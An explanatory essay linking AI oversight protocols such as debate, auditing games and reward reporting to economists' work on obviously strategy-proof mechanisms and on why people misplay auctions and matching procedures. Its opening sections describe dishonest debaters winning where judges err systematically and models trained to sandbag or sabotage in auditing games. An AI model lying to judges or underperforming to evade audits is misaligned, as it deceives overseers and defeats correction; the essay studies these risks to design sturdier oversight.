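# Debate and oversight protocols that non-expert humans can play correctly

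## What oversight protocols ask of the people in them

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks that are too hard or too long for the supervisor to check directly. For example, a person who cannot tell from reading a large program whether it works cannot reliably grade an AI system that writes such programs. Researchers have therefore designed oversight protocols, which are sets of rules for who moves when, what each party sees and what decides the result. Many protocols break a task that nobody can check as a whole into small questions that a person can answer. For some protocols, researchers have proved that an honest AI system will usually beat a dishonest one.

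Such proofs assume correct play, meaning that each person in the protocol makes the move on which the guarantee relies. A protocol that has been proven safe can therefore fail in use because someone makes the wrong move. Economists met this problem earlier, in auctions and in the clearinghouses that match students to schools. They call the rules of such an institution a mechanism, and a mechanism delivers the intended outcomes only if participants behave as predicted (Zhang, 2026, *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*). People often do not behave as predicted, even under rules that make honesty their best strategy.

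### The judge, the auditor and the reporter

In the basic version of debate, set out in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems receive the same question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and each system tries only to maximise its chance of winning. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge can decide on this last point in dispute, without comparing every possible destination. Her instruction might be to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. She must also accept that exposing one flaw in an opponent's case is enough to win, even if the opponent's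 other points still stand. Without that rule, a short exchange could not stand in for the enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find the rule unintuitive and may be tempted to keep believing a debater whose other point was more moving.

In an auditing game, one party may hide a fault and another decides where to look and what to conclude. At the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, one team built models that deliberately underperform in tests and another team tried to find them. The AI company Anthropic ran a blind version with five models. It had trained three of them to sabotage its own work, and the other two were benign. A human auditor and an automated one examined the models together. The human auditor has limited time, so she has to choose which behaviour to probe and when to stop. She then has to accuse or clear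 the model, and either verdict can be wrong.

Reward reporting is the simplest and most widely used of these procedures. A person tells an AI system how good its outputs or their outcomes are, through ratings, comparisons or stated values. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe the general method as asking people many questions about what is better or worse, training a model on the answers, and optimising the AI system to do well by that model. The method assumes that a person's reports match what she values, which may not hold even when she has no wish to mislead anyone. Irving and Askell suggest that she may answer less accurately when asked only whether she prefers A or B than when the same question comes with a relevant argument.

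### The terms of the guarantees

In economics, a game is any situation in which a participant's result depends on the choices of others as well as her own. Two children play a game when they share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece. A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, such as "take the larger piece, wherever the cut falls". For a chooser who wants as much cake as possible, that plan is a dominant strategy, because it does at least as well as any other plan whatever the other child does. Cutting the cake evenly is not a dominant strategy, because an uneven cut would do better if the chooser carelessly took the smaller piece.

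An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only her own. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. Unlike a dominant strategy, an equilibrium strategy may be best only because of what the others are doing. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of debate, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

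A mechanism is strategy-proof when honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every participant. The standard example is the sealed-bid second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder at a charity sale under this rule has no reason to bid less than an item is worth to her, since her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. She also has no reason to bid more, though this is harder to see.

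Completeness and soundness are terms from the theory of proofs in computer science. A protocol is complete if it accepts a true claim with high probability when the claim is defended honestly. It is sound if it accepts a false claim with only low probability, whatever the dishonest party does. Border control, for example, is complete if travellers with genuine passports reliably get through, and sound if forgers rarely do, however good their forgeries.

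Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give both terms an exact form. Debater A argues that a claim is true and debater B that it is false. A verifier V reads the exchange, may put questions to an oracle that stands for human judgment, and accepts or rejects the claim. For two numbers c and s, with 1 ≥ c > ½ > s ≥ 0, the protocol must satisfy two conditions:

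- Completeness: if the claim is true and A is honest, V accepts with probability at least c against every possible strategy of B.
- Soundness: if the claim is false and B is honest, V accepts with probability at most s against every possible strategy of A.

The word "every" covers only the dishonest debater, who may have unlimited computing power. The definition holds the verifier and the oracle fixed. The guarantee from such a proof therefore holds however capable the dishonest debater is, but it no longer applies if the person acting as verifier follows a different rule, or if real people answer the small questions differently from the oracle in the theorem.

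### Four departures from correct play

People depart from correct play for at least four reasons, and a designer who confuses them will fix the wrong problem. Suppose a charity auctions a used bicycle by sealed bid. Dana believes the bicycle is worth $40 to her, and the organisers want her to bid that amount.

If the winner pays her own bid, Dana has a **wrong incentive**. Bidding the full $40 that the item is worth to her earns her nothing, even if she wins. If the highest rival bid is $30, she can bid $31 and come out $9 ahead. Explaining the auction more clearly will not help, because she already understands it. The organisers have to change the payment rule, for instance by charging the winner the second-highest bid. In reward reporting, a rater paid a fixed sum per comparison has a similar reason to click through quickly. A debate judge's incentive is less clear. Irving and colleagues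 give the debaters a payoff but give the judge only an instruction, so whether she gains by departing from it depends on preferences their model leaves out, such as a wish to finish early.

Now suppose the organisers charge the winner the second-highest bid. Bidding $40 is dominant, but Dana bids $50 because a higher bid improves her chance of winning. This is a **failure of recognition**. The extra $10 matters only when the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and then she pays more than the bicycle is worth to her. To see this she needs contingent reasoning, which means comparing her two bids against each rival bid she might face. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, contrasts this with an ascending auction, where the price climbs and bidders drop out. There, Dana only has to check whether the current price is still below $40. Of the two auctions, only the ascending one meets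 Li's formal standard, obvious strategy-proofness, which requires that, wherever a participant could first deviate, the worst outcome of honest play is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating.

If the organisers told Dana to bid her value, she might not do it. The programme that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order, but in a survey Li cites, 17 percent said they had not. Li adds that participants sometimes have good reason to distrust such advice. The same programme once claimed that honest ranking was optimal when it was not, and Google made a similar mistake about its advertising auctions.

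A **slip** is simpler. Dana knows she should bid $40 but types $400. If a rival has bid $300, she owes $300 for the bicycle. She needs a confirmation screen, not a different auction format. In oversight, repetition can also help against random slips. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that running a protocol several times and taking the majority result widens the gap between c and s.

Finally, Dana may follow the instructions perfectly and still be wrong about the bicycle. Its frame has a kind of crack she always overlooks, so it is really worth only $15 to her. In an ascending auction she stays in past $15, wins when her last rival leaves at $30, and is $15 worse off. This is a **systematic error**, a mistake that recurs on the same kind of question. Dana needs a mechanic to look at the frame, because she would make the same mistake if the auction were repeated. A seller who learned that she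 misses these cracks could keep bringing her cracked bicycles.

That last possibility is why systematic error is so serious for oversight. An early experiment by Irving and colleagues shows it on a small scale, with an image classifier in place of a human judge. The classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six revealed pixels. Its mistakes were scattered across the digits when the pixels were random, but when two debaters chose the pixels and one of them was lying, the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debate still raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, but the liar's wins were concentrated where the judge was weakest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same pattern for people who review AI-generated research, with optimisation concentrating the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are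 least likely to catch. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* concludes that a debate procedure may be safe when human answers contain only random errors but unsafe with the errors that people actually make.

Obvious strategy-proofness addresses only one of these four problems, the failure of recognition. Li does not sort the cases this way, but the conclusion follows from his definition. Every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is also strategy-proof, so it removes the wrong incentive too, but ordinary strategy-proofness already does that. The stricter standard adds that the participant can see her best move without contingent reasoning. The definition compares the outcomes of strategies and does not account for the chance that she presses the wrong key. It also takes her valuation as given. In the case of the cracked frame, the comparison uses Dana's $40, so the ascending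 auction meets the standard even though she overpays.

The standard does not address even all failures of recognition. Zhang observes that a Sudoku with a unique solution satisfies a stronger version of the standard, and that chess satisfies the standard for White if White has a winning strategy. Both are hard for people because the player must find the right strategy among a vast number. A judge trying to follow a technical argument may be closer to the Sudoku player than to the bidder.

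### Where the question came from

When OpenAI announced the debate proposal in *AI safety via debate* (2018), it conceded that humans might be poor judges, either because even the simplest disputed facts would be too hard for them or because they would believe whatever they wanted to believe. The following year, Irving and Askell proposed experiments to study the problem. Language models could not yet hold a serious debate, so people would play every role, and Irving and Askell asked social scientists to help design the experiments. Each experiment would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. A win for honesty between two novices would not settle this, since practised debaters might learn to lie successfully. Irving and Askell also suggested that debate corrects the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and magnifies the biases of judges below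 it. They called the threshold an intuition and allowed that it could differ from question to question.

In one informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who picked the liar simply because she had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't know what she was thinking, so he or she never corrected her. In a second debate, on a different question, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest debater. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but the organisers changed the flow of information without changing anyone's incentives.

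UK AISI took up the subject in research agendas for the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 that has since made 60 grants. The institute's *Cognitive Science* agenda treats systematic human error as a problem of mechanism design. The institute considers the case where an AI model knows more about a task than the people rating its outputs, and asks how to collect and combine their ratings so that training still favours good outputs. Possible answers include giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several ratings and letting raters confer first. The institute also wants researchers to run oversight protocols with human participants and check whether small changes in the inputs alter the results.

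The companion agenda, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, is closer to the economists' work in vocabulary but mostly concerns the AI systems rather than the people overseeing them. Its part on bounded rationality, the study of decisions under limits of knowledge and computation, is chiefly about predicting how powerful AI systems will behave. It also suggests studying cases in which the principal (here, the human for whom the AI system acts) and the agent are both bounded, the principal much more so. Its example is a proof system from complexity theory, in which the limits are on computation. Neither agenda mentions obvious strategy-proofness.

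*AI alignment is a human problem*, a later paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's expertise. Limited counterfactual reasoning is probably closest to Dana's trouble with the second-price auction, where she has to think through bids her rivals may never make.

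## Obvious strategy-proofness and other measures of simplicity

Economists had long known that bidders make fewer mistakes in ascending auctions than in sealed-bid second-price auctions, but they had no formal explanation. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) gave one by defining when a person can see, without contingent reasoning, that a strategy is dominant. Other economists have since tightened this definition, relaxed it or proposed different ones, partly because people can find a mechanism hard for several unrelated reasons.

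### Li's definition

Li works with games written out move by move. A history is the record of all moves so far. A participant often cannot see the whole record, so an information set groups the histories that look the same to her when she has to choose. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction has only one information set, because she bids once, without seeing any other bids. A participant's strategy specifies an action for each of her information sets.

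Suppose the designer hopes that she will follow a strategy S, and she is considering another strategy S′. An earliest point of departure is an information set where S and S′ choose different actions and which she could reach under either of them. Li calls S obviously dominant if, for every alternative S′ and at every earliest point of departure,

sup *u*(*h*, *S′*, *R*, *d*) ≤ inf *u*(*h*, *S*, *R*, *d*).

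Here *u* is her payoff when play continues from history *h*, *R* is the other participants' strategies, and *d* is the results of any chance moves, such as a random draw. The left side is the best payoff she could get by departing from S, and the right side is the worst she could get by following it. Each side ranges separately over every possible *h*, *R* and *d*. Ordinary dominance is easier to satisfy because it compares the two strategies against the same behaviour by the others. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever her preferences.

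Li's definition of obvious dominance is unusually strict about chance moves. Ordinary dominance averages over them, but obvious dominance compares the worst draw under the recommended strategy with the best draw under the alternative, as it does with opponents' moves. Suppose a participant can take $1 for certain or follow an instruction that pays $100 with a probability of 99 percent and otherwise nothing. If she cares about expected money, following the instruction is dominant, but it is not obviously dominant because its worst result is $0 and the alternative pays $1. Li's definition can avoid this problem if the designer draws the lottery in public at the very end, because the lottery itself can then count as the outcome.

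The order of moves also matters, because the comparison starts where the two strategies first diverge. Two mechanisms can therefore produce the same results from the same preferences while only one of them is OSP. Under the revelation principle, designers can replace any strategy-proof procedure with a single round of simultaneous reports and keep it strategy-proof, but the replacement may no longer be OSP.

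### A bidder with a value of $3.50

Zhang gives an example of an auction small enough to write out in full. A bidder values an object at $3.50. Bids are whole dollars from $0 to $7, the highest bidder wins and pays the highest rival bid, and there is no sale if the top bids tie. She cannot bid $3.50, so her honest bid is $4, the lowest bid above her value. If she bid $3 and the highest rival bid were also $3, the tie would cause her to miss the chance to buy at $3 and gain $0.50. The table compares her payoffs from bidding $4 and $7.

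| Highest rival bid | Payoff from bidding $4 | Payoff from bidding $7 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| $1 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $2 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $3 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $4 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| $5 | $0 | −$1.50 |
| $6 | $0 | −$2.50 |
| $7 | $0 | $0 |

A bidder who reads across the rows sees that $4 never does worse than $7, and does better in three cases. The same holds against every other bid, so $4 is dominant. Li's test compares the lowest number in the $4 column, $0, with the highest in the $7 column, $3.50, regardless of row. Since $3.50 is more than $0, bidding $4 is not obviously dominant.

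In an ascending auction, the price climbs from $1 in whole dollars. At each price a bidder either agrees to it or quits for good, and the last one left pays the last price she agreed to. For a bidder who values the item at $3.50, the honest strategy is to agree up to $3 and quit at $4, and this passes the test at every price. At $2, quitting gives her $0. If she stays and keeps to the strategy, she either wins at $2 or $3, which earns her at least $0.50, or leaves with $0, so the worst result of staying is as good as the best result of quitting. At $4, quitting also gives her $0, and if she agrees she can only win at a loss or leave later with $0, so she cannot do better than by quitting.

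In the sealed auction, the chance of winning at a very low price is a reason to bid $7. In the ascending auction, that chance is gone by the time she has to decide whether to overbid, because a rival has already matched the lower prices. Experimental subjects play the honest strategy far more often in the ascending auction.

### Participants who cannot reason case by case

Li proves that his definition picks out exactly the strategies that a person could recognise as dominant without contingent reasoning. In his example, with sums of money in place of letters, a participant chooses Left or Right while someone she cannot observe chooses Up or Down. In one version of the game, Left pays $40 and Right pays $30 if the other person chooses Up, and Left pays $20 and Right pays $10 if the other person chooses Down, so Left is better either way. In another version, the payoffs for Right are swapped,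 so that it pays $10 after Up and $30 after Down, and Left is no longer dominant. If she knows only that Left pays $40 or $20 and Right pays $30 or $10, she cannot tell the two versions apart.

Li calls two games indistinguishable to a participant if they give her the same possible sequences of decisions and the same possible outcomes after each sequence. He proves that a strategy is obviously dominant in a game if and only if it is dominant in every game she cannot distinguish from it. A strategy that fails the worst-against-best test also fails this one, because the game can be rearranged so that the worst result of following the strategy and the best result of departing from it occur in the same case. She could not distinguish the rearranged game from the original, but the strategy is not dominant in it because she would gain by departing in that case.

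The third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, is a counterpart of this kind to the second-price auction. Under either rule, a bidder wins at a price no higher than her bid or else pays nothing, so a person who thinks only about possible outcomes sees no difference. Yet in the third-price auction, a bidder can sometimes gain by bidding above her value. On this account, a person who overbids in a second-price auction may be responding sensibly to the game she mistakenly thinks she is playing.

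Li's second theorem concerns trust in the organiser. Suppose the organiser can make binding promises to each participant only about things that participant could check from her own messages and the final outcome. The rules the organiser can then carry out are exactly those that have an OSP mechanism. Li's later survey describes a case where this mattered, a US Federal Communications Commission auction, completed in 2017, that paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. Each station received a series of falling offers, which depended on algorithms that checked as many as 2.7 million interference constraints. Most owners could not have verified the algorithms, but they could still see that they should stay in while the offer was above what their rights were worth to them and quit once it fell below.

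An OSP mechanism also resists some collusion, because no group can depart from honest play together and leave every member better off. The first member to depart would have to gain by it, which the definition of OSP rules out. In *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness*, Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2025) extended the requirement from individuals to groups and found that this excludes no additional rules.

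### What the standard rules out

Few mechanisms are obviously strategy-proof (OSP). Among auctions that give a single object to the bidder who values it most and charge only the winner, only ascending auctions are OSP. Li's 2017 paper covers a broader setting with payments, in which each participant either receives something or does not. Every OSP mechanism in that setting is essentially a personal-clock auction, in which a participant repeatedly chooses between quitting for a fixed result and staying in at a price that can only get worse for her.

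Requiring OSP sacrifices more when the mechanism can't use payments. Top trading cycles is a method for swapping things that people already own. Everyone points to the owner of the item they want most. People who form a loop each get the item they wanted and leave, and the others start again. Reporting preferences honestly is a dominant strategy, but Li proves that with three or more people no OSP mechanism can deliver the same trades.

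Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo want to swap flats, and each of them likes their own flat least. Someone has to reveal a preference first. Say it is Ana, who wants Ben's flat most and Cleo's second. If she says so, Ben and Cleo may want each other's flats, and Ana keeps her own. If she claims to want Cleo's flat most, Cleo may want Ana's, and Ana gets her second choice. The best result of lying is therefore better for Ana than the worst result of honesty. The same argument applies if Ben or Cleo goes first, so changing the order of questions doesn't remove the problem.

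Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved a similar result for clearinghouses like the one that matches American medical graduates to hospitals. These clearinghouses aim for a stable matching, in which no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. They usually use deferred acceptance, in which applicants apply down their lists while each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants so far. Ranking hospitals honestly is a dominant strategy for applicants. But with at least three participants on each side, there are some hospital rankings of applicants for which no stable mechanism is OSP. In the proof, the first applicant to face a real choice ranks hospital y first, x second and z third. She might get x if she answers honestly but y if she pretends to prefer z.

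The exceptions require hospitals to agree closely about applicants. If they all use the same ranking, the organiser can call applicants in that order and let each choose from the places left. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski show that an OSP mechanism also exists for any set of rankings without a cycle, where one hospital prefers applicant a to b and b to c, while another prefers c to a. In large markets with random rankings, an OSP mechanism almost never exists. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski therefore suggest that better explanations may not prevent the mistakes applicants make under deferred acceptance, and that organisers need to earn applicants' trust.

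A designer may also want to know whether an OSP mechanism exists for a new rule. *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Golowich and Li, 2021) shows that this is about as hard to determine as whether a strategy-proof mechanism exists. A computer can answer both questions quickly when the rule is given as a full table of outcomes, but both are co-NP-complete when it is given as a compact logical circuit, so computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case.

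### Planning one's own later moves

A participant in Li's model cannot reason about other people's moves, but she can plan all of her own. When she works out the worst result of staying in the auction at $2, she assumes that she will quit at $4. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) relaxes this assumption by giving each participant a planning horizon, the set of her own later decisions that she can plan now. A plan is simply dominant if the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of doing something else now. In working out these results, she allows for any move she might make beyond the horizon, including mistakes.

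If a player can plan every later move, the standard is the same as Li's obvious strategy-proofness. Pycia and Troyan call a mechanism "one-step simple" if it meets the standard for a player who can plan only her next move, and "strongly obviously strategy-proof" (SOSP) if it meets the standard for a player who can't plan ahead at all.

The ascending auction is one-step simple. At $1, the bidder with a value of $3.50 can plan to agree now and quit at $2. She then either wins at $1 and earns $2.50 or leaves with $0, so agreeing is at least as good as quitting. At $2 she replaces that plan with a similar one, to agree now and quit at $3. By repeating this she arrives at the right behaviour without planning it in advance. The auction is not SOSP, because neither choice at $1 is strongly obviously dominant. If she has no idea what she will do later, agreeing might end with her buying at $7 and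 losing $3.50, while quitting might make her miss a gain of $2.50.

A shop price passes even this strictest test, because the customer decides only once. Pycia and Troyan show that every SOSP mechanism can work in much the same way, with each participant choosing from a menu at most once. Such a mechanism is safe for someone who fears making a mistake at a later step, a risk that Li's definition leaves out, but it doesn't protect her from a mistake at the current step.

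Shorter planning horizons leave the designer with fewer options. A seller can find out which of several buyers values the object most by running an ascending auction, but not by posting a price. One-step simplicity is often a mild restriction by comparison. In the settings with payments that Li studied, one-step simple mechanisms can achieve every allocation that OSP mechanisms can. Without payments, one-step simplicity excludes some odd OSP games in which a participant repeatedly chooses between taking something now and passing, and has to look many moves ahead to see that passing is safe.

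### Standards for mechanisms that are not obviously strategy-proof

Many useful mechanisms fail Li's test, so economists have looked for ways to distinguish among them. *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2024) sorts a participant's possible situations into groups, based on how the designer divides up the other participants. Within each group, she compares the worst outcome of following the intended strategy with the best outcome of deviating. She has to reason case by case only across groups. Depending on the division, the standard ranges from ordinary strategy-proofness to OSP.

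Nagel and Saitto measure a mechanism's complexity by counting actions. As Zhang describes their procedure, it first merges a participant's consecutive decisions if she learns nothing relevant between them. It then removes, one at a time, any action whose best result is no better than the worst result of another remaining action. The mechanism's complexity is the largest number of actions left at any decision. In the sealed auction above, the procedure removes a bid of $0 because it can never win, so its best result is $0, which is also the worst result of bidding $4. Each of the other seven bids might win at $0 and earn $3.50, so the bidder with a value of $3.50 still has seven bids to compare. A designer can use the count to choose between mechanisms that both fail Li's test, including different ways of reaching a stable matching.

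Troyan and Morrill studied mechanisms in which lying sometimes helps, and asked whether a participant would notice. A lie is an obvious manipulation if its best result is better than honesty's best, or its worst result is better than honesty's worst. Suppose the winner of the $3.50 auction had to pay her own bid. With a bid of $4 she could at best break even by losing, while with a bid of $1 she might gain $2.50. Anyone can see that the lower bid has the better best result. In a strategy-proof mechanism no lie beats honesty in any case, so no lie can have a better best or worst result. The concept therefore cannot distinguish the sealed second-price auction from the ascending one, and is useful mainly where the designer could not make honesty dominant.

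When no strategy is dominant, a participant has to form beliefs about the others. A first-order belief is about other people's preferences, a second-order belief is about their beliefs, and so on. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018), by Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li (a different Li), defines a class of mechanisms for which first-order beliefs are enough. A mechanism is strategically simple if, for any first-order belief, the participant has a strategy that is best against every combination of strategies the others might play, assuming only that nobody uses a strategy when another is always at least as good and sometimes better.

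Li's survey illustrates this with a seller and a buyer who write down offers at the same time and trade if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. If the price is halfway between the two offers, the seller wants to ask for as much as the buyer will offer. His offer depends on what he expects her to ask, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to offer, and so on. If the price is instead the seller's offer, the buyer should offer his true value, so the seller can choose her price using her cost and her beliefs about his value, without considering what he believes. Suppose her cost is $3 and she thinks his value is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If she asks $7, she earns $4 with probability 4/11, or about $1.45 on average. Asking $6 or $8 would earn her about $1.36. Every strategy-proof mechanism is strategically simple, so this standard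 also does not distinguish between the two auctions.

Nagel and Saitto (2025) also propose a more permissive standard, as-if dominance. It applies when people do best by ignoring the possibility that others will react to their moves, and when nobody gains by thinking harder as long as everyone plays this way. They use it to explain eBay's auction format.

### Finding the strategy

Li's theorem assumes that a participant who cannot reason contingently still knows every outcome each of her strategies might lead to. A bidder in an ascending auction has this knowledge because the rules are short, but a chess player does not. Chess still meets Li's standard whenever White can force a win, because the worst result of a winning strategy is a win and no other strategy can do better. People often fail to play the winning strategy even in positions where computers have found one.

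Pycia and Troyan can explain why chess is hard. White has to plan many moves ahead, so a winning strategy is neither one-step simple nor strongly obviously dominant. They cannot explain why Sudoku is hard, and Zhang uses it to show that something else is missing. Suppose a puzzle has a single solution, and the player receives 1 for the correct grid and 0 for any other, with no opponent and no element of chance. If she enters the digits one at a time, a wrong digit guarantees her 0, so the right digit is at least as good whatever she does later. Sudoku is therefore SOSP and has a complexity of 1 on Nagel and Saitto's measure, which makes it as simple by these standards as choosing between two objects.

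Zhang's alternative, local improvement solvability, is about how a participant searches for the right strategy. The analyst first decides which strategies count as neighbours, such as bids one dollar apart. One strategy improves on another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. The participant starts at any strategy and keeps moving to neighbours that improve on her current one until there are none. A mechanism is local improvement solvable if she always ends at a dominant strategy, wherever she starts and whichever improvements she chooses.

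The sealed second-price auction meets this standard. When a bidder with a value of $3.50 raises her bid from *b* dollars to *b* + 1, her payoff changes only if the highest rival bid is exactly *b*, and then it changes by 3.50 − *b*. Suppose she starts at $7. Lowering her bid to $6 matters only if the highest rival bid is $6, in which case it leaves her $2.50 better off. The same reasoning takes her from $6 to $5 and from $5 to $4. She stops at $4 because bidding $3 would lose her a gain of $0.50 if the highest rival bid were $3. Her three steps cover the same three cases that separate $7 from $4 in the table, but she considers them one at a time.

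A search of this kind fails if it can get stuck. Suppose three options in a row have payoffs of 1, 0 and 2. Someone at the first option sees that its only neighbour has a lower payoff, so she stays. The same can happen in Sudoku. If two cells are wrong, correcting either one alone leaves the payoff at 0, so the player gets no sign that she is closer to the solution. It can also happen in chess, because White's strategy can contain two losing moves where correcting either one alone is no improvement.

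Zhang also gives an example of the opposite error, a game that is easy but not OSP. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives her own number plus 11 times the other player's. Raising her number by one always earns her one more, so she should pick 10. But picking 10 is not obviously dominant, because its worst result (10, when the other player picks 0) is lower than the best result of picking 0 (110, when the other player picks 10). Zhang proves that no strategy-proof way of playing the game in stages would make it obviously dominant. If each player received her own number plus the other's, there would be an OSP version in which the players take turns raising their numbers and cannot resume once they stop. The player's decision is the same in both games, so it is hard to believe that only one of them is simple.

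A weakness of Zhang's criterion is that the result depends on which strategies count as neighbours. If every strategy were a neighbour of every other, any strategy-proof mechanism would pass, and so would a Sudoku puzzle. Zhang uses the neighbours suggested by how the choice is presented, such as the next bid up or a ranking with two adjacent entries swapped. This is reasonable for bids and rankings, but less helpful when strategies have no natural order.

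The criterion casts doubt on the pessimism about matching. Both deferred acceptance and top trading cycles satisfy it if rankings that differ by one adjacent swap count as neighbours, provided that every such swap could matter in some case. If an applicant swaps two adjacent hospitals on her list, her own placement either stays the same or changes from one of those two hospitals to the other. She therefore only has to ask which of the two she prefers. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski's theorem rules out a mechanism that spares applicants all contingent reasoning, but it does not rule out explanations that let them reason about one case at a time. An applicant would still need someone to show her that a swap has only this effect, because it is not apparent from the rules of deferred acceptance.

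Obvious strategy-proofness measures whether a person has to reason through unobserved cases to confirm that a strategy is best. It does not measure how hard it is to find that strategy or work out where it could lead. Most people could therefore fail to play correctly in a mechanism that passes Li's test if they have to search a large, unstructured set of possible answers.

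## How people play strategy-proof mechanisms, and which changes help

In a strategy-proof mechanism nobody can gain by misreporting, yet many people misreport anyway. Economists have measured this in laboratory experiments, where they assign each subject a value for each item and so know which report is honest. They have also changed mechanisms one feature at a time to see whether people play better.

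### Mistakes in auctions and matching

Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) found that laboratory subjects overbid in sealed-bid second-price auctions, and later experiments have replicated this many times. Overbidding takes a few rounds to develop. *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch) summarises an experiment in which students in Berlin bid in groups of four for cash prizes worth up to €130. Each student knew what the prize was worth to her. In the first round most students bid far too low, missing their own value by more than €12 on average. Bids then rose, and eventually about 40 percent of them exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1.

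People make similar mistakes even when they have no rivals. In an experiment by Cason and Plott (2014), which Zhang cites, each subject received a card she knew was worth $2. She named the lowest price at which she would sell it, and a randomly drawn price then determined whether she did. Naming $2 is best, because she then sells whenever selling beats keeping the card. On their first try, five of six subjects named a different price.

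Misreporting also occurs when careers are at stake. Li cites the survey in which 17 percent of American medical graduates admitted to it, and an experiment by Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) in which 23 percent of medical students misreported in a similar match played for money. In a real match for graduate psychology programmes in Israel, applicants could rank the same place with and without a scholarship. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) found that some ranked it higher without one, which is hard to explain as a matter of taste.

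### Misunderstanding or fear of disappointment

Some of these applicants may have thought that asking for funding would hurt their chances of a place. If so, they misunderstood the rules. Under deferred acceptance, an applicant who doesn't get the funded place is considered for the unfunded one exactly as if she had ranked it first.

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022) offer a different explanation, expectations-based loss aversion. In their account, people compare a result with what they expected, and doing worse than expected hurts more than doing better by the same amount pleases them. They may therefore misreport to protect themselves from disappointment.

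Suppose an applicant is sure of an unfunded place and has a 10 percent chance of a $10,000 scholarship. Ranking the funded place first is worth $1,000 to her on average. Suppose she also feels gains at face value and losses at three times face value. If she wins, she compares the scholarship with the 90 percent chance of going without, and feels a gain of $9,000. If she does not win, she compares her result with the 10 percent chance of winning, and feels a loss of $1,000 as $3,000. On average, these feelings amount to a loss of $1,800 (10 percent of $9,000, minus 90 percent of $3,000), which outweighs the $1,000 she expects to gain. She does better by ranking the unfunded place first, because she then doesn't expect the scholarship and isn't disappointed.

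In the terms from Dana's auction, the applicant who misunderstands has a failure of recognition, and the applicant who fears disappointment has a wrong incentive. A clearer explanation could help only the first. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for people who care only about the place they get, but the second applicant also cares how it compares with what she hoped for. She would need a procedure that lets her choose after she knows whether the scholarship is available.

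Most of the evidence from auctions suggests that people depart from honest bidding because they misunderstand the mechanism. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2017) changed how much subjects stood to lose by departing from the honest bid in a sealed second-price auction, and bids changed sharply. A bidder who knows that honest bidding is the dominant strategy has no reason to respond to such a change. McGee and Levin (2019) found that similar changes made little difference in ascending auctions. The evidence from matching is harder to interpret, because changes that make a matching procedure easier to understand often remove uncertainty as well.

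### Asking for one choice at a time

Li's 2017 experiments included a matching procedure called serial dictatorship, in which people choose in order of priority. Groups of four subjects divided four objects among themselves. In one version they submitted ranked lists, and a computer gave each subject in turn the highest object on her list that was still available. In the other they picked for themselves when their turn came. Both versions are strategy-proof, but only picking in turn is obviously strategy-proof (OSP). The allocation that honest play would produce was reached in 64 percent of games with lists and 93 percent of games with picking in turn. The most common mistake on the lists was to swap the two best objects.

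Both explanations can account for this gain. A subject who picks in turn doesn't have to imagine what might be left when the computer reaches her. She also doesn't risk hoping for something she won't get, because she can see exactly what she can have.

Bó and Hakimov (2024) tested a format between these two, which they call pick-an-object. Each participant picks one object from a menu. If she later loses it to someone with a better claim, she picks again from a smaller menu. The format is not OSP, since she may not receive the object she picks. Zhang reports how often subjects played honestly under serial dictatorship and under top trading cycles with priorities, which determine who has first claim to each object.

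| Rule | Ranked list | Pick-an-object | OSP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, priorities without a cycle | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, priorities with a cycle | 35% | 55% | none exists |

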